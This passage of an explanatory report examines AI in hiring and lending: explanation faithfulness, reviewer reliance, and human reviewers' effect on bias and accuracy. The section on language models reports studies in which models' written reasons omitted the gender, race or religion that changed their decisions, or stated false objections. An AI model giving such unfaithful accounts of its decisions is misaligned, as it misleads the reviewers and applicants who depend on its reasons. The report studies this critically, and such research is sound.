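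An interpretable model shows exactly how the lender calculated an applicant's score, but it does not settle the "real" reason for a refusal or show why people default. Rudin acknowledges that when features overlap, quite different models can predict equally well. She regards this as an advantage because experts can choose the most sensible one. To an applicant it may look arbitrary, since one model might refuse him for high debts and an equally accurate one for low savings.

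Rudin's claim about accuracy is also harder to apply to hiring, where much of the information is free text. An employer could use a language model only to find facts in each CV, such as a licence or years of experience, and the line where each fact appears. A simple points model could then rank the applicants. Recruiters could check every step, but the ranking would not count any strength the employer had not thought to include.

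### When a language model writes the reasons

Many tools have a language model both rank the candidates and explain the ranking, instead of using a points model. The explanation is further output from the same model, not a record of the calculation, though it may read like a recruiter's notes. A language model generates text piece by piece, based on all the text that comes before, including the candidate's name. If the ranking comes first, the model generates reasons to fit it. Reasons generated before the ranking may influence it, but so may anything else in the CV.

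Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects what influenced the result. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which omit something that mattered, from unsound ones, which include something that did not.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for factors that influenced the decisions of seven language models from 2025 but were missing from their written reasoning. They used 1,336 pairings of a CV with a job description and 2,500 synthetic loan applications. They created two versions of each pairing or application that differed in a single attribute, such as the applicant's gender, and compared the decisions. When the decision changed, they checked whether the attribute appeared as a justification in the written reasoning. They counted an influence as unmentioned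 if it appeared as a justification in at most 30% of those cases.

In the hiring task, Arcuschin and colleagues found unmentioned effects of gender in five models and of race or ethnicity in five. These changed the share of candidates invited to interview by about three to five percentage points. In the loan task, unmentioned effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 points. Two models also approved more applications when the applicant wrote in a formal tone. All the gender effects favoured women and all the race effects favoured minorities, although they caution that other features of the test documents may have affected the direction of these effects.

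Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another with identical finances. The two differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model justified the rejection by describing the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem, and the approval by saying that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. It didn't mention religion in either explanation. An underwriter who read just one of them would have had no reason to doubt it. Over all 2,500 applications, the approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher for applicants from minority religions.

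*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports larger gaps in hiring. In simple tests, instructions not to discriminate kept the models' decisions even. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or a requirement to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black over White candidates and women over men. The models' written reasons remained neutral and did not reveal the pattern.

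Karvonen and Marks then found the patterns of internal activity that corresponded to race and gender, and set them to a neutral midpoint while the models ran. This reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every case and usually to less than one, which is good evidence that information about race and gender had influenced the decisions. The method also worked when the only clue was membership of a college's alumni network, which an employer would probably leave in an anonymised CV.

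A model's stated reason can also be false. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) had small language models choose among possible answers to quiz questions and state what was missing from an option they had rejected. The text given to the models contradicted about a third of their specific objections. Rastogi also added the supposedly missing fact and asked again. In one group of models, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but in another group there was no clear difference.

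These were small models and the "candidates" were not job applicants, so the figures don't carry over to commercial recruitment tools, but the method does. If software ranks someone low for lacking budget experience, a recruiter can first check the CV for that experience, then add a line about it to a test copy and see whether the rank changes. Running the CV again under a different name would test whether the name affects the rank without appearing in the explanation.

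### Trust, agreement and correct reliance

Even faithful reasons are useful only if they help reviewers tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Many studies instead ask participants how much they trust a system or count how often they agree with it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reserves the term "appropriate reliance" for accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice.

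Suppose a reviewer handles 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 64 of 80 | 70 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 12 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Agreement with the AI | 72% | 84% |
| Correct decisions | 76% | 76% |

In this invented case, the reviewer makes no more correct decisions with the explanations than without them, and catches only half as many of the AI's mistakes. The system still looks more successful because the reviewer's agreement with the AI rises by 12 points.

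*Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025) used a simulated loan task, in which average trust was 2.98 out of 5 without explanations and 4.22 with interactive ones. The results do not show whether anyone made better loan decisions, and with only 15 participants, even the trust ratings are uncertain. Trust is also a limited guide to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between people's stated trust and their agreement with AI advice was 0.43, so differences in trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement.

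Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, measured how often people made correct decisions in a loan task. They recruited 288 people, who on average reported little experience of approving loans, and paid them a bonus for each correct answer. After a practice session, each participant decided on eight applications. Some had no AI help, some saw the AI's prediction with its confidence and general accuracy, and the rest also saw an explanation. The explanation consisted of similar past applicants, SHAP values, an if-then rule or counterfactuals. The AI was right about five of the eight loans.

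In the researchers' planned test, no type of explanation significantly improved accuracy. The coefficients reported from later, unplanned analyses suggest that people who saw counterfactuals rejected more of the wrong recommendations and accepted about as many of the right ones, which is what an explanation should achieve. But each participant saw only three wrong recommendations, so another experiment would have to confirm the result. Participants also found counterfactuals harder to understand than SHAP values.

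The AI's stated confidence had a much clearer effect. High confidence more than tripled the odds that people agreed with the AI. Among these eight loans, the AI was right in only two of the four high-confidence cases and in three of the four low-confidence ones. The researchers had chosen the loans to include many errors, so this is weak evidence about confidence scores in general, but it does show that people readily follow a confidence figure even when it doesn't help them.

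Other research gives little reason to expect lists of important features to help much. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found no evidence that such lists, similar examples or a combination of the two improved any form of reliance over advice alone. Raees and Papangelis reached a similar conclusion about both types in their review of 22 studies. Interventions that made people think for themselves, such as having them commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, had better results. However, 20 of the 22 studies used novices, and experienced underwriters or recruiters may benefit more from explanations. The next section covers an experiment on hiring and lending by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in which reviewers saw LIME explanations.

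### Explanations that make mistakes more convincing

A fluent explanation may make a wrong recommendation more persuasive, because it gives a reviewer reasons to accept it that she would otherwise have to find herself. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. They asked 320 people to predict either whether a person earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. All participants saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, and three quarters also saw its written explanation, in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

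The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy, but people followed the AI more often when its output came with a neutral explanation. Persuasive explanations had a similar but less certain effect, and the extreme ones had a smaller effect, perhaps because readers found them overdone. The sober style of a typical business report may therefore win more agreement than an obvious sales pitch.

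Marusich and colleagues then separated right predictions from wrong ones. With explanations, agreement with wrong predictions rose at least as much as agreement with right ones, which would explain why accuracy did not improve. They had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the overall rise in agreement.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports slightly more hopeful results. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. People overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance, so the gain did not come from catching more errors. For an organisation that employs reviewers to catch mistakes, this matters more than the overall gain.

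The content of an explanation may matter more than its style. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted income or reoffending with the help of an AI's recommendation, and an algorithm chose which analyses written by a language model to show them. When the recommendation was wrong, the algorithm was more likely to choose an analysis that contradicted it. Participants made more accurate decisions and relied on the AI more appropriately. A lender could do a simpler version of this by always showing the evidence on both sides. For the man with heavy debts, the screen would show the 1.3 points in his favour as well as the 1.2 against him.

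The objection is therefore right about explanations that only justify the recommendation. But these experiments may underestimate how much explanations can help a professional. In the tasks of Marusich and of Cau and Spano, participants saw the same kind of information about each person as the AI did, so they could disagree with its judgement but couldn't discover that it had missed something. An underwriter with a recent payslip or a recruiter who can phone a candidate has more information to check the AI's reasons against.

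### When the reviewer's judgement counts

A model supports a decision if its features are legitimate, its stated reasons match how it produced the score, and the reviewer has information and authority that could change the outcome. An explanation alone is not enough. If the lender automatically refuses everyone who scores below 1.6, the three-feature model makes the decision, even though anyone could check the arithmetic. This is true even where applicants are entitled to reasons, as they are under some laws covered in later sections.

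Suppose instead that an underwriter reviews the man's application before the lender replies. He tells her that a car loan costing €300 a month ends next month, and sends her the contract. His remaining debt payments will be €900 a month, or 36% of his income, so his score will be 2.3. The underwriter knows how much this matters because she can see that his debts alone kept him below the cut-off. With a black box, she would know only that his score was too low. She could still approve the loan, but she would be guessing whether the new fact outweighed whatever had lowered his score.

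An accurate explanation does not make up for a bad feature. If the model deducted points for the shape of the man's face, the explanation would show the underwriter the deduction, but it would not help her decide how much weight his face deserved. The lender should use the five-step test to remove the feature before any reviewer has to deal with it. A language model's explanation may omit the feature's influence entirely, in which case the reviewer would not know to object.

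Reviewers need authority in practice as well as on paper. If accepting a refusal takes one click and overriding it takes a written report and a manager's signature, an underwriter with 60 files to finish will override only the most glaring errors. The Polish employment advisers described earlier had a formal right to override but often little freedom to use it. A recruiter has no real authority over candidates she never sees because the software ranked them too low.

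An organisation can test whether its model only supports decisions by asking what a reviewer could learn about an applicant that would lead her to overrule the recommendation. For a mortgage or a senior appointment, the answers are usually easy to find. For a €150 purchase in instalments, the reviewer may have the same data as the model and only a few seconds to read it. The lender would then do better to treat the decision as automated, spend the money for reviewers on testing the model, and refer applicants to a person if they dispute a fact or supply a new one.

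## Do human reviewers correct discriminatory recommendations?

Reviewers who can see an AI's reasons and have the authority to overrule it may still pass on its discrimination, or add their own. In two experiments, biased recommendations shifted people's choices in the same direction as the bias. Recruiters at a Danish job portal, by contrast, contacted a more even mix of women and men than their software recommended. The three groups worked under very different conditions, which probably explains much of the contrast.

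### Choosing between two applicants

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the only one of the three studies that included lending, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. The study first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany act as applicants, completing two short online tasks in February 2023. In the task that stood in for a job, they had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could, and completed 61 on average. In the task that stood in for a loan, they decided how much to repay if a banker lent them 100 points and they turned these into 300. They could keep everything without penalty, but on average chose to repay 108 points.

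The researchers trained models on these results to identify the top 30% in each task. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score based on applicants' answers about their motivation and self-confidence. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality. Both generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The fair models left out these two protected characteristics, but income or education could still act as a proxy for them.

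In the summer of 2023, 1,411 HR and banking professionals in the two countries judged the applicants. Each saw 12 pairs and chose one applicant from each pair to hire or lend to. In most pairs, the applicants differed in gender or nationality. 460 professionals decided without AI, 474 used a fair model and 477 used a generic one. Plus and minus signs, calculated with LIME, showed how each feature had affected an applicant's grade, so users of a generic model could see when a woman lost marks for being a woman. The researchers also told these users that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

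*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the full report on the experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, explains how the choices affected everyone's earnings. An HR professional received 4 points for every sum the hired applicant had completed, minus a wage of 100 points, which went to the applicant. Hiring someone who had completed 61 sums therefore earned the professional 144 points, or about €6.19 at €4.30 per 100 points. A banker received whatever the chosen borrower had decided to repay, and the borrower kept the rest. Only one of each professional's choices counted for payment, but nobody knew which. The professionals therefore had a financial reason to pick the better performer, even if that meant using gender to guess who it was.

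### How a weak influence reversed a preference

The professionals did not follow the AI closely. Even when it graded one applicant two levels above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. They followed the fair models no more than the generic ones, although they knew which kind they were using.

The generic models still changed who was chosen. Without AI, the professionals favoured women over men with similar features. This preference disappeared when they used a fair model and became a preference for men when they used a generic one. The generic models also led participants to discriminate against Italians. The fair models did not reduce nationality bias, perhaps because many participants preferred applicants from their own country.

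A weak influence can have this effect if it nearly always pushes in the same direction. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pairs, each with one man and one woman, reviewers without AI choose the woman in 530. An AI then recommends the man in 900 pairs and the woman in 100, and each recommendation raises the recommended person's chance of being chosen by six percentage points. Reviewers now choose the woman in only 482 pairs, so they slightly favour men.

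In this example, reviewers agree with the AI in about 54% of cases and override it in the other 46%. An employer that only counted overrides might conclude that its staff were overseeing the AI effectively. To discover the reversal, it would have to compare the people chosen with the AI to those chosen without it.

### Agreeing when it suits

Reviewers may accept a recommendation because it matches what they already wanted, a pattern known as selective agreement. Before choosing, the professionals in the experiment rated how important each feature was, including gender and nationality, and stated which type of applicant they preferred. These preferences influenced their choices whether or not they had AI support. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants overrode the fair models partly to suit their own preferences, and followed the generic models more often when the recommendations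 matched those preferences. The full report also cites research in which police officers selectively followed AI advice that matched their professional judgement.

Selective agreement can add a reviewer's bias to the model's. Suppose an underwriter slightly distrusts young applicants and uses a model that also gives them lower scores. She accepts its refusals of young people without much thought. When it refuses someone older, she checks more carefully and sometimes finds a good reason to approve the loan. Each override may be justified, but only older applicants benefit from her scrutiny.

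The researchers also tested an argument made in 2023 by Khan, an economist at Queen's University, that a fair AI could help a prejudiced reviewer discriminate more effectively. For example, a manager might hire a man unless the woman is at least two points better. If her true score is 7 and the man's is 6, the manager might misjudge them as 8 and 5 without AI and hire the woman. An accurate AI would show that she is only one point better, so he would hire the man. The researchers found no sign of this effect. Participants' stated preferences influenced their choices about equally with a fair model, a generic model or no AI.

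That result also leaves some doubt about how deliberate the selective agreement was. Participants may have combined the AI's grade with their own judgement, without looking for advice that suited them. Being asked for their preferred gender and nationality just before choosing may also have made them pay more attention to these features than they would in ordinary work.

### Company interests and unclear instructions

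The researchers then interviewed 13 of the professionals and asked them to think aloud as they repeated part of the exercise. The professionals distinguished their own biases from those of their organisation and of society, but they saw their role as representing their employer and showed little willingness to challenge its guidelines. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the research, reports that professionals often put company interests ahead of fairness.

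This is a problem for any arrangement that relies on reviewers to object. If a bank judges underwriters by their default rates, and a model predicts defaults slightly better by using a proxy for nationality, an underwriter who overrides it may harm her record. She is also unlikely to treat the model's bias as a mistake if it matches company policy.

The interviewees wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. They thought they were better than AI at judging individual circumstances and "soft" qualities, and they doubted that software could rate an interview, but they were more willing to use AI to analyse data or make trivial decisions. They also complained that they never learned whether their decisions, or the AI's, had turned out well. Thirteen volunteers can't show how common these views are, but their request for guidance is reasonable, because reviewers who are told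 to "use your judgement" could override a recommendation on the basis of either a new payslip or a dislike of Italians.

### How far the experiment resembles real decisions

Adding up numbers for five minutes is a narrow test of a job applicant. The repayment game resembles a real loan even less, because it measures how generous or trustworthy someone is, while many real borrowers default because they lose their income. Players had no repayment history and faced no consequences for keeping the money. Participants found the exercise relevant to their work, but questioned the choice of features and how the AI presented its advice.

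The researchers also set aside no separate data for a final check of the models' accuracy. They trained each model on four fifths of the data, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every fifth had been used for testing. They reported accuracy of about 85% for the fair models and 91 to 92% for the generic ones, but acknowledged that they may have overestimated how well the models would work on new people. The professionals judged applicants from the same group that had supplied the training data. It is therefore uncertain whether most of the professionals would have earned more by always following the AI. The professionals' reactions to the grades are better evidence, since they did not depend on the models being accurate.

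### Shortlists that copied the AI

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues at the University of Washington found that participants agreed much more closely with biased advice. They had 528 people in the United States shortlist candidates for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. They recruited participants from an online panel and paid them a flat fee, with no bonus for good choices.

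In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. Other volunteers had checked that these four had similar qualifications. The fifth was clearly unqualified and was there to test attention. All the candidates had men's names, and their names and membership of student or cultural associations suggested their race. Anyone who chose three qualified people had to choose two from one racial group and one from the other.

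Participants completed the first round without AI and three more with simulated AI recommendations. In one of these, the AI favoured neither group. In another, it was moderately biased, either at rates based on how three real language models had ranked similar CVs or at the same rates in the opposite direction. In the remaining round, it was severely biased, recommending both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The table gives the results for well-paid occupations, averaged over the three racial comparisons.

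| AI's bias | AI recommendations favouring White candidates | Shortlists with a White majority |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 49% |
| None | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate, towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate, towards the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Severe, towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe, towards the other group | 0% | 9% |

The participants' choices closely matched the moderately biased AI, and they resisted only a little when the bias was total. Results for low-paid occupations were broadly similar. The 90% figure should be compared with the 49% of shortlists that had a White majority without any AI. The severe bias towards White candidates therefore changed about 41 shortlists in every 100, or roughly four in five of those that would otherwise not have had a White majority.

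Even people who called the AI's advice unimportant sometimes followed it. Among them, severe bias in line with common stereotypes changed the results by only four percentage points on average. Severe bias against the stereotypes, such as favouring Black candidates for well-paid jobs, changed them by 49 points. The contrast suggests that people recognise a familiar prejudice more easily than an unfamiliar one, but it needs confirmation because the researchers were exploring many possible influences.

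Current language models may well have biases that reviewers do not expect. In *BiasLab*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, in 12 languages, to agree or disagree with statements about work, and all ten favoured female managers and older workers. The test involved no real candidates, but Arcuschin and colleagues also found that models favoured women when assessing CVs. A reviewer who looks only for discrimination against women would miss a bias in their favour.

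In the University of Washington study, some participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates. The test measures how quickly people pair things, in this case race and social status. Those who took it first made choices that went against racial stereotypes about 13% more often. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) suggests that adding such tests to hiring training may reduce bias. But none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant, and test scores did not predict people's choices, so employers should not rely on the tests without better evidence.

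### Recruiters who could search for more people

Both experiments used simulated decisions, but Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 real vacancies that recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, handled from April 2023 to July 2025. Kaya works for Jobindex. For each vacancy, software recommends 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. The recruiter can check the list or skip it, then search the database with keywords and filters. Jobindex tells recruiters to contact between 15 and 25 people for each vacancy.

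The search results hide candidates' names, photographs, dates of birth and gender. The recruiter still sees details such as work experience, education and skills, some of which may act as proxies for characteristics such as gender. To measure the balance between women and men, the researchers inferred gender from first names where candidates had not stated it. When they tested this method on people whose gender they knew, it classified 94.5% of them, almost always correctly.

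They used a measure called conditional demographic parity. It requires women and men to have the same chance of selection within a defined group, such as people qualified for the job. The researchers expressed it as a ratio:

CDP ratio = P(selected | woman, *Q*) / P(selected | man, *Q*)

*Q* is the group within which they compare people, and a ratio of 1 means equal selection rates. If *Q* contains 10,000 women and 10,000 men, and recruiters contact 854 of the women and 1,000 of the men, the ratio is 0.854. Unlike the adverse impact ratio, this ratio always divides women's selection rate by men's, so it is above 1 if women's rate is higher.

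| Who chose the candidates | Women's selection rate relative to men's |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who checked the list, all candidates contacted | 0.854 |
| – candidates chosen from the list | 0.791 |
| – candidates found in later searches | 0.876 |

The figure for AI alone is hypothetical. It shows what would have happened if, for each vacancy, Jobindex had automatically contacted as many of the AI's top-ranked candidates as the recruiter actually contacted.

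The best evidence that recruiters improved the balance comes from the 37,070 vacancies where they checked the list. The AI's top-ranked candidates had a ratio of 0.710, and the people recruiters picked from the list had a ratio of 0.791. Both figures cover the same vacancies, so differences between jobs can't explain the gap. The balance also improved as recruiters looked more closely, from 0.734 among all the candidates they viewed to 0.783 among those whose CVs they opened and 0.854 among those they contacted.

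These ratios do not show how much of the remaining gap was discrimination, because for the main results *Q* was everyone with an available CV, regardless of qualifications. For example, a database might contain 1,000 women and 1,000 men, with 800 men and 200 women working in building trades and the rest in care. If recruiters contact 10% of the building workers and 5% of the care workers, they contact 90 men and 60 women. The ratio is 0.67, although women and men in the same field had the same chance of being contacted. The mix of vacancies is unlikely to explain the whole gap at Jobindex, because men still had the higher contact rate within about 85% of the 87 job categories. But even people in the same category may differ in experience or qualifications.

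### Did checking the AI's list help?

Kaya and Bogers conclude that combining recruiters with AI produced the fairest results, and suggest that seeing the recommendations improved the recruiters' later searches. This may be true, but the recruiters chose when to check the list, often based on the vacancy's industry and how difficult it seemed. The ratio for contacted candidates ranged from 0.37 in telecommunications to 3.19 in hairdressing and personal care. If recruiters checked the list more often in fields where women did well anyway, the combined method would look fairer even if the list had no effect.

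The AI's own rankings give some reason to suspect this. Its top candidates had a ratio of 0.710 for vacancies where recruiters checked the list and 0.699 for all vacancies, which implies roughly 0.68 where they skipped it. The software had already produced the list before recruiters decided whether to look, so this difference of about 0.03 probably reflects the vacancies and the candidates available for them. The difference between recruiters who checked the list (0.854) and those who skipped it (0.813) is not much larger, at 0.041. The study's text gives this difference as 0.063, but that is the gap between later searches (0.876) and recruiters who skipped the list.

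The study is good evidence that these recruiters contacted a more balanced group than the AI would have, but weak evidence that using the AI made the recruiters themselves fairer. Jobindex could settle whether it did by choosing at random which vacancies come with a list. The study also can't show whether the final hires were more balanced, because Jobindex seldom learns who gets the job.

### Why the results differ

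The studies differ in several ways at once, so no comparison between them can isolate a single cause.

| | Joint Research Centre | University of Washington | Jobindex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | HR and banking professionals | Online participants | Working recruiters |
| Task | Choose one of two applicants | Choose three of five candidates | Contact 15 to 25 people |
| Protected characteristic | Gender and nationality shown | Race suggested by names and associations | Gender, names and photographs hidden |
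| AI's bias | Strongly towards men, less towards Germans | From none to total | Women's selection rate 0.70 of men's |
| Time | 12 pairs in a short online session | Four minutes per five CVs | Varies with workload |
| Other candidates available | None | None | The whole database |

The task in the Washington experiment probably made its results more extreme. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants had little besides race and the AI's advice to break the tie. In the Joint Research Centre experiment, applicants differed in education, income and interview score, which gave participants other grounds for a decision. Recruiters at Jobindex could look for the specific skills a vacancy required.

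Hiding gender makes it harder for recruiters to act on prejudice, but also harder to notice when the AI favours men. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have aimed for diversity, consciously or not. Because names and photographs were hidden, a simpler explanation is that the recruiters used different criteria from the AI, which happened to favour men less. The AI had learned from earlier recruitment, including a period when recruiters could still see names and photographs, so it may have preserved preferences that recruiters could no longer act on so easily.

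A strong bias may be easier to notice than a moderate one. In the Washington experiment, people clearly departed from the AI's pattern only when it recommended everyone from one group and nobody from the other. Real systems are more likely to have moderate biases, such as the small gaps in interview rates that Arcuschin and colleagues found, and nobody could recognise gaps that small from five CVs.

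Having more time may also help reviewers choose more evenly. The Washington participants had less than a minute per CV, while Jobindex recruiters had no fixed limit and opened an average of about 24 CVs for each vacancy. However, Jobindex tells recruiters to spend less time on each vacancy in busy periods, and the study did not measure whether individual recruiters chose more evenly when given longer, so the effect of time is plausible but unproven.

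Jobindex is more distinctive in letting recruiters search for other candidates. In both experiments, the researchers had fixed the set of candidates in advance. Jobindex's most balanced result, 0.876, came from searches that recruiters made after checking the list. A reviewer who can only approve or reject the AI's suggestions cannot find a qualified woman whom the AI left out.

The model's design can also change how people respond to its recommendations, even when they are displayed the same way. Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, showed people eight biographies and asked them to pick the four that described someone in a given occupation. Participants followed a simple word-count model more closely than a neural network, although the two were about equally accurate. Some models reduced gender bias in the joint decisions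 and others increased it. An employer therefore can't predict how fair the final decisions will be by testing the AI and its recruiters separately.

### What the results suggest about lending

The Joint Research Centre experiment is the most direct evidence about lenders, since half of its participants worked in banking. It suggests that underwriters may often disagree with an AI and still adopt its bias, even after a warning. But the main estimates combine bankers with HR staff, and the repayment game left out the credit history and bank transactions that an underwriter would normally use, so the experiment can't show how large the effect would be on real loans.

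The Washington results are most relevant to borderline loan applications that look equally risky. An underwriter with a few minutes and no new information may follow the model's recommendation in these cases. Unlike the participants in that study, she usually judges each applicant separately against a cut-off, so approving one person does not require her to reject another. This gives her more freedom to correct an unfair refusal, but makes a pattern of them harder to notice.

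In the earlier example, a lender refuses 28% of one group and 37% of another. An underwriter who saw 20 typical applications from each group would expect about six refusals in the first and seven in the second. She couldn't tell such a small difference from chance, and might not know which group each applicant belonged to. The lender could detect the disparity across thousands of decisions if it had lawful and reliable information about the groups.

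Jobindex's method of comparing the AI's recommendations with recruiters' final choices would also work for a lender. The lender could record each recommendation before the underwriter sees the file, then check whether the underwriter's overrides narrowed or widened the gap between groups. It could also hide names and photographs from underwriters once another employee or system had verified the applicant's identity, although other features might still act as proxies for group membership.

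The benefit of searching for more candidates is harder to reproduce in lending. An underwriter can't search a database for people who never applied, or for those an automatic cut-off has refused. She can ask applicants for another document or offer them a smaller loan, but only if their applications reach her.

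## When do human overrides make decisions more accurate?

An override makes a decision more accurate if the reviewer has relevant information that the model lacks and gives it the right weight. Most of the evidence is consistent with this. In several field studies, researchers followed loans and new employees long enough to see whether people who overrode a recommendation were right, and the results depend largely on what those people could find out.

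### How much new information it takes

The man whom the three-feature loan model refused had a 75% chance of repaying, or odds of 3 to 1. If a repaid loan earns the lender €1,000 and a default costs it €5,000, lending to him loses €500 on average (0.75 × 1,000 − 0.25 × 5,000). The lender breaks even at odds of 5 to 1, or a repayment chance of about 83%. Overriding the refusal is therefore profitable on average only if what the underwriter learns about him raises the odds above 5 to 1.

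How far a fact raises the odds depends on how much more common it is among people who repay:

new odds = old odds × (share of repayers with the fact / share of defaulters with the fact)

For this man, the ratio in brackets has to exceed 5/3, or about 1.67. Both shares must describe applicants with the same score as his, or the underwriter would double-count information already reflected in the score.

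Suppose the lender has refused 200 applicants like him, of whom 150 would have repaid and 50 would have defaulted. One underwriter asks them all for a bank statement and approves those with enough savings to cover three months of payments. She approves 90 of the good borrowers (60%) and 15 of the bad ones (30%), so the ratio is 2 and the odds of repayment rise to 6. The lender earns €90,000 on the repaid loans and loses €75,000 on the defaults, a net gain of €15,000.

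Her colleague phones the same 200 people and approves those who sound honest. He also approves 90 good borrowers, but he approves 27 bad ones with them. The ratio is only 1.11, the odds rise to 3.3, and the lender loses €45,000. Yet he could name as many good borrowers whom the model had wrongly rejected as she could.

A guarantor, or proof that a recorded missed payment was the bank's mistake, might also justify an override. A confident manner or a shared home town probably would not, and neither would the man's six years in his job, since his score already includes them. In hiring, a former employer's confirmation that a candidate has run a shop of the same size could justify interviewing someone the software ranked low, but a pleasant chat about football could not.

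The further an applicant is below the cut-off, the stronger the new evidence has to be.

| Model's estimate of repayment | Odds | Ratio needed to justify approval | Average loss if the override rests on nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 1.25 | €200 |
| 75% | 3 | 1.67 | €500 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 3.33 | €1,400 |
| 50% | 1 | 5 | €2,000 |

If savings double the odds of repayment at every score, they justify approving an applicant at 75%, whose odds rise to 6, but not one at 60%, whose odds rise only to 3. An underwriter who approved everyone with savings would be using relevant information but weighing it wrongly.

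### Managers who hired against a test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015 working paper; final version 2018) studied 15 firms that hired people for routine service work, similar to data entry or call-centre jobs. The firms introduced an online test of skills, personality and job fit. An algorithm scored the answers green, yellow or red, and managers could still hire whom they liked. Employees hired after the test was introduced stayed about 25% longer, which mattered to these firms because their median worker left after 99 days.

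The researchers then looked at 445 managers and counted an exception whenever one hired a yellow candidate while passing over a green one, or a red candidate while passing over either. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. Managers who made more exceptions got worse results. An exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with job tenures 6 to 7% shorter, even among managers at the same location with similar applicants.

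Employers rarely learn how the applicants they passed over would have done, but here some of them were hired in a later month. Green candidates first passed over for a red one stayed about 14% longer than the red candidate did, and yellow candidates stayed about 12% longer. Green candidates passed over for a yellow one stayed 4% longer, which could be chance. The managers also don't seem to have been accepting shorter stays in return for higher productivity, because exceptions were not associated with higher output per hour where that data was available.

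This was not an experiment, and Hoffman and colleagues could not see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may reflect a green candidate declining an offer. However, the result held in applicant pools with many green candidates. The managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Making exceptions might turn out better for a senior post, where an interviewer can discuss a candidate's past work in detail.

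### Recruiters who tried less when the AI was better

In Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a working paper from about 2022, 181 professional recruiters each judged 44 applications for a job that needed mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths skills, so the right answers were known. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work with no AI or with one that was right about 75% of the time, right about 85% of the time, or almost never wrong, and told them which they had.

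| AI's own accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Average time per application |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72% | 20 seconds |
| About 75% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| About 85% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Over 99% | 85% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the 85%-accurate AI spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those with the 75%-accurate AI, and were no more accurate. Dell'Acqua concludes that a better AI can lead to worse decisions because people stop paying attention. The evidence for the drop in effort is stronger than the evidence for worse decisions. The two groups made the right decision about whether to interview someone 75% and 74% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. Recruiters with the worse AI did better only on a measure that also counted how confident they were.

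Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the headline result would replicate, partly because the descriptions of the two AIs differed in wording as well as in percentages. He draws the opposite lesson from the same figures, that the recruiters should have relied on the AI more. If they had accepted every recommendation from the 85%-accurate AI, they would have been right 85% of the time.

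The reported figures are consistent with his argument. Recruiters overrode the AI that was 85% accurate in about 26% of cases. The figures imply that, in every 100 applications, roughly 8 overrides corrected a mistake and 18 introduced one. With the near-perfect AI, almost every override was a mistake. The recruiters had a short CV and could not phone the candidate or set a maths problem, so they had little information that the software lacked. Paying more attention would have helped only if the CV contained something the software had missed.

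### Lenders who could move a slider

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports an experiment on discretion among people who had extra information. It covered 428 firms that sell goods to other businesses and let them pay later, which makes each sale a short loan. The firms subscribed to a service whose neural network recommended a credit limit for every customer. From the end of November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the firms could raise or lower that limit with a slider, and were told to use it to apply their own expertise and private information.

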